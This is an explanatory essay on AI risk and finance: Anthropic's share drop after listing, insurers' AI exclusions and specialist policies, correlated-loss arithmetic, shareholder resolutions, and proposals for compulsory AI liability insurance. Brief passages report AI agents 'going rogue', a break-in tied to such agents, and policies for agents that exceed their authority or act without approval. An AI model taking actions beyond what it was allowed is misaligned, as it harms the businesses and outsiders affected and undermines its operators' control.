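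On Friday 20 November, Anthropic's shares were trading at $87.28, about 10% below Thursday's close. Nvidia was down about 6% and AMD more than 8%, so Anthropic fell only a little more than other AI companies. The Korea Times lists the worries of the previous month: slow returns on AI spending, political obstacles to new data centres, and turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been ousted. It also quotes the portfolio manager Robert Pavlik, who did not believe investors saw anything "inherently wrong with the company".

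On Monday Nvidia reinstated Huang and AI shares rallied, but Anthropic's did not. On Tuesday they slipped to $82.78, just under the offer price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions high valuations, rising interest rates, share sales by insiders and competition from cheaper open-weight models. Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold shares worth about $280 million, less than 2% of their holdings, to the banks that ran the listing. Early falls like this are common. Facebook's shares dropped below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after about a month.

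Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, said that if companies built fewer data centres, Anthropic would develop more slowly, earn less and be worth less. Before the listing, when the only prices for Anthropic came from betting and futures markets, thezvi saw them fall about 4% on news that the company's revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months.

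## What insurers and voting shareholders do about AI danger

Shareholders may accept danger because they also own the profits. An insurer receives the same premium however well its customer does, so it cares mainly about what can go wrong. News that adds $1 billion to the expected accident costs of a $1,000 billion company barely moves the share price, but an insurer covering those costs in full would have to charge at least $1 billion more. Liability insurers pay only what the customer legally owes, up to a limit, so they too can ignore harm for which nobody can sue.

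Insurers can also refuse cover or attach conditions to it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper, points out that building owners obey fire codes largely because they could not otherwise get fire insurance. It argues that insurers could similarly discipline users of AI, but are withdrawing instead. Among other remedies, the paper recommends licensed bodies that would check AI systems, an idea that its sponsor, Fathom, promotes.

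### Losses that arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, total claims have a standard deviation of

$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

so $130 million is enough in nearly every year. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and a fault in it would hit them all at once. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. If investors want 8% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, the insurer must collect about $900 million in premiums instead of $100 million.

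According to *The coverage gap*, by the newsletter writer aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one widely used model.

Insurers also have little data. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in 2025 and said that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data".

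### Exclusions on paper and in use

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies (recounted in The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose coverage because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

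Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against injury and damage claims. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes their scope.

| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
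|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026. Just 16 insurers could account for nearly all of them, because an insurer that filed all three forms in all 49 states would have made 147 filings. According to The Information, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by April.

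An insurer that files an AI exclusion gets permission to use it but may never do so. AIG has said it has no plans to apply its exclusion. A spokesman said in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. In November 2026 Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. Insurers that exclude AI risk losing customers, since most businesses now use it.

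### Specialist cover

Several companies sell policies written for AI. These limits come from CSIS and Hindustan Times.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that falls short of an agreed accuracy | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI systems certified against its own safety standard | $50 million |

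AIUC comes closest to the fire-code approach, because outside testers check its customers' AI agents every quarter. But Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. A strict insurer could count any frontier model as a black box.

### After the rogue agents

Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting an exclusion for AI agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in six days later. CSIS treats the planned exclusion as evidence of how insurers reacted to the break-in, but the dates don't support this.

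In late August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI. QBE, a large insurer, said it treated AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions for events where one model causes losses at many organisations.

The break-ins also raised the question of whose insurer pays. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the law firm Stewarts thinks a typical cyber policy may well protect the victim, because it covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is. The cyber policy of the company that ran the agent may not cover attacks on outsiders. If so, the victim's insurer pays for a lab's accident unless it can recover the money from the lab.

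Brokers opposed the exclusions. In October Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. Its chief executive, John Doyle, predicted "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh's position is unsurprising because it represents insurance buyers.

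Some insurers expanded their cover. The summer's accidents seem to have worried insurers but also created a market for AI policies. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that Coalition, a cyber insurer, added AI cover in December. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a Cowbell policy, on sale from January 2027, for small businesses whose AI agents exceed their authority or act without approval.

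### What the labs can buy

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, about $1 for every $2,800 of its 2026 valuation. The largest labs would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, according to George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement. CBS News quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophe.

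Both labs have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can buy some protection from other insurers, but the lab still pays for any losses they don't cover.

A lab without insurance has more reason to be careful than one whose insurer pays for all its losses. But so far the uninsured losses have been small compared with the labs' resources. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals less than 2% of what it raised at its listing, and investors bought the shares knowing about the gap in its insurance.

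Labs also pass losses on by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $100,000 in that period and lost $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most 1% of its loss from OpenAI. If the customer's own insurer had excluded AI, it would bear the other $9.9 million itself. People it had harmed might then get nothing if the loss bankrupted it. Copyright claims are an exception, because the main labs promise to cover customers against them. Injured people who are not customers have not agreed to any limit and can sue the lab, but they will often have to prove negligence.

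Exclusions might still hurt labs by scaring off their customers. CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is "effectively prohibited", and a bank that stopped using AI agents would stop paying for them. Losing that business could slow the labs more than any fall in their backers' share prices. There is little sign of this yet. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through 2026, though few exclusions were in force. A blanket exclusion would also treat a careful lab's model the same as a careless one's, so neither lab would gain by making its model safer.

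### Resolutions at annual meetings

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions at its annual meeting. These resolutions usually only advise the board, even if they win a majority. The results below come from Grogan-Fenn's *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (2026), Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard*, Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). They include Apple and IBM for comparison.

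| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI | over 36% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether its checks stop customers using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | over 26% |
| IBM, 2026 | A proposal on AI | 2.4% |
| Meta, 2026 | A proposal on the use of data for AI | Defeated by a wide margin |
| Alphabet, 2026 | One vote for every share | 31% |

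The proposals at Apple and Microsoft asked for information, not for slower development. Microsoft's shareholders were worried about how military customers and others might use its technology, a real danger but a different one from the danger that made OpenAI pause its training. A Catholic religious order leads the campaign. It and its fellow filers held more than $300 million of Microsoft shares in 2026, up from $80 million a year earlier. The proposal was due for another vote on 8 December. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* reports that the board opposed this and the three other shareholder proposals on the ballot.

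Alphabet's founders and other insiders had enough votes to decide the result because their Class B shares carry ten votes each. Support for equal voting was 31%, but would have been an estimated 96% without those shares. If all Class B holders voted against it, these figures imply that ordinary shares supplied only about 32% of the votes cast. An AI safety resolution would then have failed by about two to one even if every other shareholder had supported it. All ten shareholder proposals lost that day. Meta also has two classes of shares, and all ten proposals at its 2026 meeting lost too.

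AI proposals also failed at IBM, Apple and Microsoft, which have no founder shares with extra votes, so founders' votes explain only some of the defeats. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* notes that large fund companies have reduced their support for many resolutions on topics such as climate change, workforce diversity and executive pay.

Regulators have also made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC said it would stop ruling on most companies' requests to exclude them. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. Across American companies, environmental and social proposals fell from 482 in the first half of 2025 to 275 in the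 first half of 2026, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*. In September 2026 the SEC's chairman proposed to end the agency's oversight of the process.

A defeated resolution costs a company almost nothing. A 26% vote in favor may embarrass directors into publishing a report or meeting the filers, but it does not make an accident more expensive. Such votes seem unlikely to change how a lab trains its models, especially at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority.

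### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear power stations must. A lab would then pay premiums for its risk every year, not only damages after an accident, and its insurer would want to inspect the models because it would have to cover the losses. The case for mandatory insurance is stronger if the law also imposes strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove negligence.

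Suppose the law required $20 billion of cover. If insurers put the yearly chance of a full payout at 1% for a careless lab and 0.2% for a careful one, the expected yearly claims would be $200 million and $40 million. The careful lab would save $160 million a year, which would pay for a good deal of safety research. But the saving would not persuade a lab to delay a model for six months, since it would cover only about a day and a half of what Anthropic will owe SpaceX for computing. An insurer's right to refuse cover would matter much more than its prices, because a lab without a policy could not legally operate.

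The main objection to relying on insurance is that no insurer could pay for a catastrophe. An accident that cost society $2 trillion would be more than 130 times the size of the entire cyber insurance market, which was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power and in 1957 passed the Price-Anderson Act, which divides payment into layers. Each operator's own insurance pays first, then the industry pays jointly, and the government backs both. A July 2026 report by AIUC, written with insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines an AI version with about $500 million in the first layer and tens of billions in the second.

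Unlike ordinary insurance, the joint layer would give each lab a financial reason to press its rivals to be careful, because it would have to help pay for their accidents. But the government's layer would relieve labs of the cost of the worst accidents, which they already have the least incentive to prevent. The AIUC report itself warns that the American government's similar guarantee for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy.

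The record of cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers would be strict. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied it, conclude that insurers competed on price, required little security, and may have helped to finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. They may well be right about chatbots and faulty software, but a market that can handle thousands of such claims could still be unable to pay for a single disaster.

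Lawmakers have shown little interest in making labs pay more. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A bill in Ohio would make it harder to sue over an AI system once a licensed body had verified it, and one in California would protect certified systems from some claims. Verification might prevent accidents, but if one happened anyway, these bills would leave victims with more of the cost.
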